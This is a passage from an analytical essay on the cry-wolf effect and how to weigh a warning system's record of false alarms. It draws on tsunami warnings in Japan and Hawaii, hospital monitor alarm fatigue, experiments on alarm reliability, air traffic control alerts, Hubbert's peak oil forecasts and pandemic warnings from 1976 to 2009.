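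These explanations depend on people believing official information. A resident of Iwate who trusted the agency completely would have expected a 3-meter tsunami and might have felt safe behind a higher wall. A resident who had learned from 2010 to expect less than the forecast would also have felt safe. If both stayed, that would not show how much harm the 2010 warning had done. Researchers would need to compare people who had different experiences in 2010 but heard the same forecast in 2011. The agency's review does not list earlier false alarms among the problems it found, though it mainly examined the agency's own operations.

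The agency introduced a new warning system in March 2013. If it suspects that its quick estimate of an earthquake's magnitude is too low, it assumes the largest earthquake it considers possible in the area. The first warning then describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving a height, and may compare it to the 2011 disaster. Height estimates in numbers follow after about 15 minutes. While a warning is in effect, the agency reports small early waves only as "Currently Observing," so that people do not mistake them for the whole tsunami.

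When the agency does give a height, it uses five classes instead of eight and announces the upper limit of the class. For example, it announces any estimate above 3 meters and up to 5 meters as "5 m." This makes underestimates less likely, but waves will often be smaller than the announced height even if the estimate is exactly right. Someone who counts every shortfall as a failure would conclude that the forecasts had become worse when only how they were announced had changed.

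### The Kamchatka warnings of 2025

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula tested these changes on July 30, 2025, Japan time. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025) reported that Japan issued evacuation warnings for more than two million coastal residents. One woman died when her car went over a cliff on the way to higher ground. Ten people in Hokkaido were injured while evacuating, and 11 others suffered heat exhaustion.

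The waves were smaller than the first estimates suggested. The Nation's *Tsunamis observed in Japan after Kamchatka Quake* (2025) reports 1.3 meters at Kuji, in Iwate, and 80 centimeters or less at several other places. An ordinary tsunami warning in Japan covers estimates above 1 meter and up to 3 meters, and the agency announces them all as "3 m." The wave at Kuji was therefore within the warning's range, though less than half the announced height. Places with waves below 1 meter needed only an advisory, the level below a warning.

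Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, surveyed residents of Shingu, a coastal city about 2,800 kilometers from the earthquake. Nobody there felt strong shaking. The city received an advisory at 8:37, a warning at 9:40 and an evacuation order at 10:51, and the tsunami reached about half a meter. Only 18% of the 283 respondents evacuated. The rate was 31% among those who thought they were inside the mapped flood zone and 11% among those who thought they were outside it. According to Hasegawa and Takabatake, a government survey in other parts of Japan also found low evacuation rates.

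Of those who stayed, 54% said they thought their location was safe and 24% cited work, so these figures may not reflect a cry-wolf effect. Some of those who felt safe may have been right. The flood map assumes a tsunami of about 14 meters from a nearby earthquake, so a home could lie inside the zone and still be well above a 3-meter wave.

Among those who did leave, 81% said official information had prompted them, so the warnings still influenced some people. Hasegawa and Takabatake compared residents by where they thought they were, not by how many false alarms they remembered, so their online survey shows that many people stayed but not whether earlier warnings were the reason. The survey also drew few older people, and respondents were recalling events from about three months earlier.

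After the same earthquake, people in Hawaii disagreed about whether the warning had been a false alarm. An opinion piece in Civil Beat (2025), a Honolulu news site, acknowledged that the forecasting models had been accurate, with gauges recording waves of 4 to 5.7 feet. It blamed officials for issuing the same orders statewide, which caused gridlock even in areas the tsunami did not affect, and said many people had described the episode as "crying wolf." Wiens (2025) rejected that description on the same site in *Don't Be Complacent. These Alerts Aren't False Alarms*.

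Whether the warning was a false alarm depends on the definition. According to the Washington State Tsunami Program's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026), American centers issue a warning when they expect waves of at least 3 feet and flooding on land. The measured heights exceeded 3 feet. But by Bernard and Titov's definition, residents who evacuated a neighborhood that did not flood experienced a false alarm. Their experience is a reason to draw smaller evacuation zones, but not to doubt the next forecast of wave height.

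### Replacing the instrument

A false alarm ratio describes the warning system that produced it, so it can become outdated when the instruments improve. In an invented example, 100 large earthquakes occur across the ocean from an island, and 10 of them flood it. Officials using the old instruments evacuate the island for all 10 floods and for 30 harmless tsunamis, so 75% of evacuations are false alarms. Deep-ocean sensors then let them avoid 24 of the 30 needless evacuations without missing a flood. The false alarm ratio falls to 6 in 16, or 37.5%, and the likelihood ratio of an evacuation order rises from 3 to 15. A resident who still relied on the old record would think an evacuation order meant a 25% chance of a flood, when the chance had risen to 62.5%.

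Real improvements are harder to measure. Bernard and Titov report that forecasts using the sensors agreed with tide gauges to within 80% for eight tsunamis between 2006 and 2010. This is encouraging, but both worked at the laboratory that developed the sensors, and the accuracy of height forecasts doesn't show what share of warnings are false alarms. In 2011 the new method correctly forecast flooding in Hawaii six hours before the Japanese tsunami arrived, and nobody in Hawaii died. But in October 2012 officials evacuated Waikiki for predicted waves of 7 feet, and none exceeded about 2.5 feet, according to Civil Beat's *A History of Tsunamis in Hawaii* (2011), which the site later updated.

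Hawaii also sounded evacuation alarms in 2010 and 2025. With only four such events, counting one differently changes the false alarm ratio by 25 percentage points, and people still disagree about how to count 2025. The old 75% ratio is out of date for tsunamis from across the ocean, but there are too few cases to replace it with a precise figure.

For tsunamis from nearby earthquakes, the old record of false alarms is still relevant, because forecasters have to issue the first warning before a wave reaches any sensor. In June 2005 an earthquake off northern California set off a warning for the whole coast from Vancouver Island to Mexico. Some seismologists thought forecasters should have been able to cancel it within minutes because the earthquake's motion was sideways, but the warning lasted more than an hour. The weather service replied that sideways earthquakes can cause underwater landslides,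 which can cause tsunamis.

In December 2024, long after the sensor network expanded, another sideways earthquake set off tsunami warnings in California. Berkeley Science Review's *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* (2025) argues that San Francisco Bay should never have received a warning, and notes that the ocean buoys detected disturbances of barely an inch. The sensors could help forecasters decide when to cancel the warning, but they had not replaced the step that produced it. Likewise, anyone who says past false alarms shouldn't count against a new method of forecasting AI should be able to name the step the new method replaces.

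A new instrument is a reason to discount old false alarms only if it is working. In July 2025, Civil Beat's *Tsunami Prediction Has Gotten Much Better. Hawaiʻi Just Needs More Data* reported that some deep-ocean buoys were not transmitting, including one off the island of Hawaii that had been adrift since May. Where such gaps leave forecasters with only seismometers and tide gauges, the old false alarm ratio is again the better guide.

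## Hospital alarms and experiments on alarm reliability

Hospital alarms provide unusually good conditions for learning how far to trust a warning. A bedside monitor can sound more often in a day than tsunami sirens do in a lifetime, the alarms all come from the same device, and a nurse who checks on the patient usually finds out within minutes whether anything is wrong. Researchers can also time each response, and in a laboratory they can set in advance what share of the alarms will be true.

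### How patient monitors produce alarms

Intensive care monitors track breathing, blood pressure, blood oxygen and, through electrodes on the skin, the heart's electrical activity. An alarm goes off when a measurement stays outside its limits for a few seconds, when a program detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a sensor has a fault. Movement can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm, so a patient brushing their teeth can set off an alarm meant for cardiac arrest.

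An alarm can also be true without requiring any action, for instance if a patient's heart races for five seconds and then settles. Some hospital researchers therefore avoid the term "false alarm." They call an alarm valid if it correctly describes the patient's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, staff to treat the patient or consult a colleague. A nurse deciding whether to walk to the room mainly needs to know how many alarms are actionable.

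Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. Four nurse researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms warning of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

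That false alarm ratio varied greatly between types of alarm. About 97% of alarms for one kind of slow heartbeat were false, compared with only 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A nurse who applied the overall figure to every alarm would badly underestimate how likely alarms for the most dangerous conditions are to be real.

The overall figure also depends heavily on one patient, who produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. The electrical signal from this patient's heart was weak in most of the monitor's channels, so the program kept missing heartbeats. False alarms that share a cause count as far fewer independent failures. But even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false.

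Many true alarms needed no treatment. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after setting aside one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute when the alarm limit was 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

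### Response times in a children's hospital

In 2010 the press reported the death of a patient at a prestigious American medical center. The patient's monitor had repeatedly sounded an alarm for low heart rate, but none of the unit's staff remembered hearing it. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue, in which staff hear alarms so often that they stop noticing them.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, looked for this effect by filming 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, with up to six small cameras in a patient's room. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable.

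The researchers then looked at alarms that could signal a threat to life and that sounded when no staff were in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in, and counted the same patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours. The table shows the response times from their statistical model.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
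|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The raw figures for the ward show a cry-wolf effect less clearly than this suggests. The median response was slightly faster after 80 or more non-actionable alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The average was slower because some delays were very long, with a quarter of the alarms in the noisiest group going unanswered for more than 57 minutes. Nurses may have stopped listening, but they may also have just checked the patient or been busy with someone else. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were.

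Researchers at the same hospital later filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms (about 0.4%) were actionable. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how quickly nurses responded. Response times did vary with other circumstances, as these adjusted medians show.

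| Faster responses | Time | Slower responses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | Other alarms | 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse had one patient | 3.5 minutes | Nurse had more than two | 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | Nurse had a year or more | 8.8 minutes |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed action | 5.5 minutes | They had not | 10.7 minutes |
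| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | Family present | 11.7 minutes |

Most of these differences are what we would expect if nurses were estimating the danger. They responded faster to lethal rhythms and to patients who had needed help before, and more slowly when a relative was there to call for help. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average. The hospital took this to mean that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. The average comes from at most 50 alarms, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nurses had stopped paying attention to alarms in general.

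The larger study deserves more weight on whether a recent run of useless alarms slows nurses down, because it adjusted for other influences. Its result also makes sense if nurses learn from the alarm record. By Laplace's rule, a nurse who had seen 50 actionable alarms among 11,745 would expect 0.43% of future alarms to be actionable. After another 80 useless alarms, the estimate would still be 0.43%. An experienced nurse therefore learns little about the monitor from one afternoon of useless alarms, but may learn that a particular patient's electrodes are loose.

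### Repeated computer alerts

Doctors have a similar problem with software that interrupts them to warn of a drug interaction or remind them of an overdue test. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations for ignored alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. One is overload, where clinicians have too much information to sort through. The other is desensitization, where any alert loses its effect as people get used to it.

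The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

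Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitization. If desensitization were important, clinicians should have accepted new reminders less and less often over time, but acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not follow this pattern. Six reminders is a small sample, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

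The finding about repeats also has more than one possible explanation. A repeated reminder often contains no new information, so a doctor who has already considered it can reasonably dismiss it. But if a reminder reappears until the doctor acts, ignoring reminders causes more repeats, rather than the reverse. With more than a million alerts, the researchers could not check which ones deserved a response.

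### Attempts to reduce alarms

Staff may not notice the improvement when a hospital removes useless alarms. In the pilot project reported in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue in an Intensive Care Unit*, a hospital changed its monitors' default settings and trained its nurses. Alarms fell from 64,500 to 49,319 (24%), but the nurses' alarm fatigue did not improve. Only 24 nurses completed the second survey, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

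The disappointing result may have another explanation. If 1% of alarms are actionable, as on the children's ward, and a hospital removes 24% of all alarms without losing any actionable ones, the actionable share rises only to 1.3%. A nurse who responded exactly as the evidence warranted would hardly change their behavior.

Delaying alarms might remove many more of them. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a recent study of a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have stayed silent for all of those, but it would also sound 30 seconds late in a real emergency. Nurses who wait to see whether an alarm stops by itself are doing the same thing, so a short delay in responding is not always a sign of neglect.

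There is still little evidence on newer remedies. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, discusses ranking alerts by severity, asking clinicians to justify overriding the most serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts based on how each prescriber usually responds. All three have proved feasible at single hospitals. The last is risky because the software could learn to hide a type of alert that a doctor wrongly ignores.

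New devices can add to the problem. Another recent review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. In some cases staff turned the alarms off or avoided using them.

### Experiments with false alarms

Experiments can vary an alarm's reliability while holding everything else constant, which hospital studies can't do. Some of the earliest work appears in *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. His basic method was to threaten people with an electric shock, cancel it, and later threaten them again. In one version, participants had three minutes of warnings before the shock and could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

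Breznitz tried to separate the effects of false alarms on fear from their effects on protective behavior by changing how long people had to decide. The distinction is useful because someone can feel calmer after a canceled threat and still take the precaution. Feeling calmer can also be rational, since an experimenter who has canceled one shock may well cancel another.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, a pattern called probability matching, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm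 Responses*, reported that alarm urgency and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true wastes information. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Someone who answers every alarm will be right 75% of the time, but someone who answers a random 75% of them will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because they ignore some true alarms and answer some false ones.

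Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found less matching. They asked 56 students to run a simulated chemical plant, in which an alarm flagged possibly defective containers, while doing arithmetic. Students earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

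Of the 56 students, 35 either answered at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90% of them. On average, though, students answered more alarms when more were true, so the averages looked like matching. Where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 students ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. These students had practiced with feedback, knew the exact reliability and could earn money for good decisions, which may be why more of them found the better strategy than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues.

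In all five groups, the alarm went off for 80% of defective containers and 40% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. The researchers changed the share of true alarms only by changing how common defects were, from about 5% of containers to about 82%. Students who ignored the alarm when 10% of its warnings were true therefore had no reason to think it worked less well than the alarm other students obeyed. They were right to ignore it because defects were rare and missing one was no worse than intervening needlessly.

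### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

Users of an unreliable alarm have to decide whether to act when it sounds and whether to relax when it doesn't. Manzey and colleagues follow the researcher Joachim Meyer in calling acting on an alarm "compliance" and not acting during silence "reliance." In Meyer's account, compliance should depend mainly on how often alarms are true, and reliance on how often silence means safety.

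False alarms alone are no reason to distrust silence. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast may also detect every fire, so its owner can ignore some alarms and still trust its silence. Students in the chemical plant experiment mostly acted on this difference, seldom intervening without an alarm unless silence had become a poor sign of safety. When only 41% of silences meant that a container was sound, two students intervened almost every time. But other experiments have found that false alarms can reduce reliance on silence as well as compliance with alarms.

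People also make this mistake when choosing between warning systems. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked how much participants would pay for signals with different error rates. Participants did not reduce their offers enough for signals with frequent false positives when the bad event was unlikely, or for signals that often missed the event when it was likely. The researchers concluded that participants probably treated the two kinds of error as interchangeable.

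### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers get frequent false alerts in a job where a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Their software warns them if two aircraft seem about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records of 497 alerts to check whether each one was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long this took. Of these alerts, 47% were false.

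Wickens and colleagues compared alerts from five air traffic control facilities. Where false alerts were more common, controllers responded to true alerts no less often and no more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. A comparison of only five facilities could have missed a small cry-wolf effect, but the results do not support the idea that false alerts inevitably make people careless.

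The controllers could see the aircraft on their screens, so they did not have to judge an alarm by its record alone. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm against other data. This greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even though checking took time away from another task. Making the checks more laborious did not change the result, but giving participants an additional task did.

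Air traffic controllers elsewhere may see very different rates of false and nuisance alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for American aircraft en route were nuisances. They based this partly on which alerts controllers answered, so the estimate can't show whether controllers were ignoring alerts they should have answered. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace to be false.

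### Learning or fatigue

A slow response is an error only if a faster one was warranted under the cost–loss rule. In the chemical plant experiment, the two kinds of mistake were penalized equally, so the best policy was to ignore alarms that were usually false. Ignoring them also left students more time for arithmetic. Similarly, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with a cockpit alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but they got better at a task resembling flying the plane.

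In a hospital, missing an emergency can be far worse than checking an alarm unnecessarily. Suppose 25% of alarms are true and a missed emergency is as bad as 100 wasted checks. For every 100 alarms, the expected losses, measured in checks, are as follows.

| Policy | Checks made | Emergencies missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Answer a random 25% | 25 | 18.75 | 1,900 |
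| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 25 | 2,500 |

Matching is now nearly as bad as ignoring every alarm. At these stakes, any alarm with more than a 1% chance of being true is worth answering. A nurse who correctly believes that most alarms are false could therefore still be wrong to ignore them.

People may match without having thought of the alternative. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports experiments with money at stake in which many people who matched rated the all-or-none strategy as better once they heard it described. People who matched also scored lower on a test of whether people question an intuitive answer. These results suggest that a short explanation could improve some responses to alarms even if the alarms were no more reliable.

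But a real nurse may be unable to answer every alarm. The 11,745 alarms in the second Philadelphia study came to about 21 per patient per hour, so a nurse with three such patients would hear roughly one a minute. Each check would delay other checks, medicines, feeding and other work on the ward. The best policy is to give priority to alarms that are more likely to be real and that signal greater danger. A nurse who answers 10% of alarms this way may appear to be matching, but will miss far fewer emergencies than someone who picks 10% at random.

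Nurses desensitized to alarms should be slow to answer even the dangerous ones, so the Philadelphia nurses' quick responses to lethal rhythms suggest that they had learned which alarms to discount rather than become desensitized. Workload clearly mattered too, since nurses with more than two patients took three times as long to respond as those with one. Experienced nurses' slower responses are harder to interpret, because these nurses may have learned which alarms they could safely leave or may have become complacent.

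Staff can also discount alerts without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said that staff did not rely on their system's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved." Desensitization, however, explains the death reported in 2010 better than a considered judgment does. Staff must hear an alarm to decide that it can wait, and nobody on that unit remembered hearing one, although people may also forget alarms that they heard and dismissed.

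A nurse on the Philadelphia ward could learn in a single shift that most alarms were harmless, but learning about actionable alarms would take much longer, because 551 hours of filming captured only 50 of them. Nurses also get quick feedback only if they check on the patient. A nurse who ignores an alarm that then stops may count it as false without ever finding out whether the patient had briefly been in danger.

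## Long-range warnings about oil depletion and pandemics

A nurse can check an alarm within minutes, but a forecast that oil production will peak in ten years takes ten years to check, and by then other people have usually made new forecasts. Warnings about pandemics and human-level AI have similar records. The oil forecasters kept making the same mistake, whereas the pandemic warnings were about different viruses, so the outcome of one was a much poorer guide to the next.

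### How Hubbert drew his curve

In March 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert told an oil industry meeting in Texas that American crude oil production would peak within about 15 years. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert 1956) starts from the fact that oil forms so slowly that the supply is effectively fixed. Annual production must therefore begin at zero, rise to one or more peaks and return to zero. The area under a graph of annual production over time is the total amount of oil ever produced, so it can't exceed the recoverable supply.

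Hubbert plotted past oil production, estimated the total that could be recovered, and extended the curve so that the area under it equaled that total. Each rectangle on his graph stood for 25 billion barrels, so his estimate of 150 billion barrels for the United States allowed six rectangles. Past production had already filled a little over two. Old fields decline slowly, so much of the remaining oil had to go under the downward slope. That left only a few years of growth, and he put the peak at about 1965. Adding another 50 billion barrels, as much as eight giant East Texas oil fields, moved his estimate of the peak only to about 1970.

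*Peak oil 20 years later* (2018) explains that on a symmetric, bell-shaped curve, production peaks when about half the oil is gone. Americans had produced 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956. If the total was 150 billion, the halfway point of 75 billion was nine years away at 2.5 billion barrels a year. If the total was 200 billion, the halfway point of 100 billion was about 16 years away at 3 billion a year. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about the total by a third and still miss the date by only about seven years, which made the forecast look very safe.

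### American production after 1970

US oil production did peak in 1970 and then fell for 38 years, and Hubbert became famous. According to *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023), the US National Academy of Sciences later called the theory a "mathematical proof." Hubbert's forecast was a little less exact than people remembered, since his main estimate put the peak in 1965 and only his higher one put it in 1970. Later admirers credited him with a single forecast of 1969, give or take a year.

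Then companies learned to extract oil from dense shale by drilling sideways through it and cracking it with high-pressure fluid. The first four figures below are Deming's, and the last follows from the daily average for 2025.

| Year | US crude oil production (billion barrels) |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | 4.0 |
| 2019 | 4.5 |
| 2025 | 5.0 |

Deming calculates that US oil production in 2019 was more than six times the level on even Hubbert's higher curve for that year. The United States had produced 239 billion barrels in total by 2021 and has set new annual records since. If production peaks when half the recoverable oil has been extracted, the recoverable total must be more than 478 billion barrels, over three times Hubbert's main estimate.

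The US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects US crude oil production to keep growing. Its *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) gives an average of 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025 and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026. In a July forecast reported in JPT's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026), the EIA expected production to reach 14.2 million in 2027 because of higher prices and more productive shale wells.

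Hubbert's own lecture contained an example of what would go wrong. Oil production in Illinois boomed after 1905, when geologists could find oil only from rocks visible at the surface, and then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 explorers began using the seismograph, and by 1940 the state had reached a second peak much higher than the first. Anyone who had fitted a single curve to the first boom would have missed the second peak. Hubbert also knew that estimates of recoverable oil tended to grow. A respected geologist had recently put the Middle East's total at 155 billion barrels, and Hubbert had to raise it to 375 billion.

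He did consider better extraction methods, but he thought they would improve too slowly to affect the date of the peak and would instead make the later decline gentler. That was reasonable for the 15 years he had in mind. He also counted a trillion barrels in American "oil shale" separately, but this rock has to be heated to yield oil, and the recent growth has not come from it.

Someone planning American oil imports in 1956 would have done much better by listening to Hubbert than by assuming that production would keep growing. Deming therefore goes too far in claiming that the method never had any predictive value, on the grounds that Hubbert admitted a production curve could have several peaks. Deming is openly hostile, and spends several pages on Hubbert's politics in the 1930s, which have no bearing on whether the forecast was sound. But Deming is right to be cautious about the forecast's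 success, because production can follow the curve without the resource running out. Production of anthracite coal in Pennsylvania followed a neat Hubbert curve because people stopped wanting it, even though plenty was left.

### The forecasters who came after Hubbert

Hubbert also forecast that world oil production would peak around 2000, assuming 1,250 billion barrels of recoverable oil. When oil prices jumped in 1973 and 1979, many analysts announced that the world would soon run out of oil, but prices later collapsed.

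In 1998 two petroleum geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, forecast in *Scientific American* that production of conventional oil, the kind that flows from ordinary wells, would begin to decline before 2010. They knew about the false alarms of the 1970s and dismissed them as emotional and political reactions with no scientific basis. Their own forecast used a refined version of Hubbert's method and records from some 18,000 oil fields. The world had used about 800 billion barrels of conventional oil, and they estimated that known fields would yield another 850 billion and undiscovered ones 150 billion, for a total of 1,800 billion.

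Campbell and Laherrère did more than repeat Hubbert's argument. Official figures showed reserves growing, but much of the growth came from companies raising their estimates for old fields. Campbell and Laherrère assigned each increase to the year the field was found. By this count, discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s. In the 1990s, companies were finding about 7 billion barrels a year while the world used more than three times as much.

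An editor's introduction to Campbell's *Looking back 10 years* says the article paved the way for a series of books on peak oil. In 2004 the consulting firm PFC Energy predicted that oil production would peak between 2010 and 2015. According to Resilience's *Dire Prophecy*, a reprinted news story, PFC officials first debated whether to risk their reputation by siding with people whose pessimistic predictions had been wrong before. The decline in discoveries helped persuade them to go ahead.

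Campbell and Laherrère were partly right. They warned of steep price rises, and oil went from under $15 a barrel in 1998 to a brief high of about $147 in 2008. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, judged that conventional crude had probably peaked in 2006. But Campbell and Laherrère also expected total production of conventional and unconventional oil to begin a lasting decline in less than ten years, and it did not. They allowed for a generous 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over 60 years, but wrongly doubted that companies could expand production quickly. American production more than doubled between 2008 and 2018.

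The shared error was to treat the oil recoverable with current methods, at roughly current prices, as close to the final total. Fitting a production curve to a fixed total is sound mathematics, but the total grows when high prices pay for new techniques. The geologist A. I. Levorsen made this point before Hubbert's lecture, at a United Nations conference in 1949. He said that estimates of undiscovered oil merely reflected the technology and geological understanding of the time, and would probably keep rising. Hubbert replied that the amount of oil in the ground does not depend on anyone's opinion. That is true, but the amount people can extract also depends on technology and prices.

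A listener in 2004 therefore had good reason to count the earlier failures against PFC. The firm was new to the debate and had no failed date of its own, but its evidence from declining discoveries came from the same method as Campbell and Laherrère's forecast. That method tracked discoveries of conventional oil and gave little indication of what drillers might do with rock they had always ignored. The listener should also have counted the method's success in forecasting the 1970 peak in US production, so the record justified doubting PFC's warning but not dismissing it.

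World oil production will peak eventually despite these failures, and current forecasts of when mostly rest on different reasoning. Demand peaks before 2030 in all three scenarios in the IEA's 2024 outlook. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that the agency then revived a scenario that assumes no new government policies, in which demand rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050.

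According to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, the main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition, even though the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had caused what the agency called the largest energy shock in history. A new scenario explores how countries might respond by using less imported fuel. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* gives the size of the possible reduction. If oil use peaks because people switch to electric cars, that will not prove Hubbert's followers right. Their record is also weak evidence about the IEA's forecasts, which depend more on policy and technology than on geology.

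### Swine flu in 1976 and bird flu in the 2000s

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus that scientists believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), told his superiors there was a strong possibility of widespread swine flu the following winter, but gave no probability. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

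The virus never spread beyond the base. Officials began vaccinations in October and stopped them in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. By then doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

The predicted epidemic did not happen, so the warning was a false alarm in the simplest sense. Preparing for it may still have been sensible, because under the cost–loss rule even a small chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 could justify making the vaccine. Vaccinating healthy people after months without a case outside Fort Dix is harder to defend. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favor stockpiling the swine flu vaccine instead, which would have kept most of the protection without the side effects.

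The next major warning was about H5N1, a bird flu virus that infected 18 people in Hong Kong in 1997 and killed six. It returned in 2003, and by the end of 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed roughly 470 human cases, about 60% of them fatal. Nearly all the victims had caught it from birds, but scientists feared that the virus would adapt to spread easily between people.

In September 2005 David Nabarro, who was coordinating the United Nations' response, said that an influenza pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The next day WHO gave a range of 2 million to 7.4 million for planning purposes. Both were estimates of the death toll if a pandemic occurred. Predictions that an H5N1 pandemic would arrive within a few years were false alarms, but a decade without one is very weak evidence against the claim that it could happen. The virus has since spread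 to many mammals, including American dairy cows from 2024.

### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 scientists identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. WHO declared a pandemic on June 11. By August 2010, when WHO declared the pandemic over, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths.

Most people who die of influenza are never tested for it, so the true figure was much higher. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood of the CDC and colleagues estimated about 284,000 deaths in the first year, with a range of 152,000 to 575,000. That is similar to the toll of seasonal flu, but about four in five of the dead were younger than 65.

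Governments had prepared for something far worse than the 2009 swine flu pandemic, partly because they had planned with H5N1 in mind. In July 2009 British officials gave 65,000 deaths as a reasonable worst case for the country, which went on to record 457. Many people mistook the worst case for a prediction.

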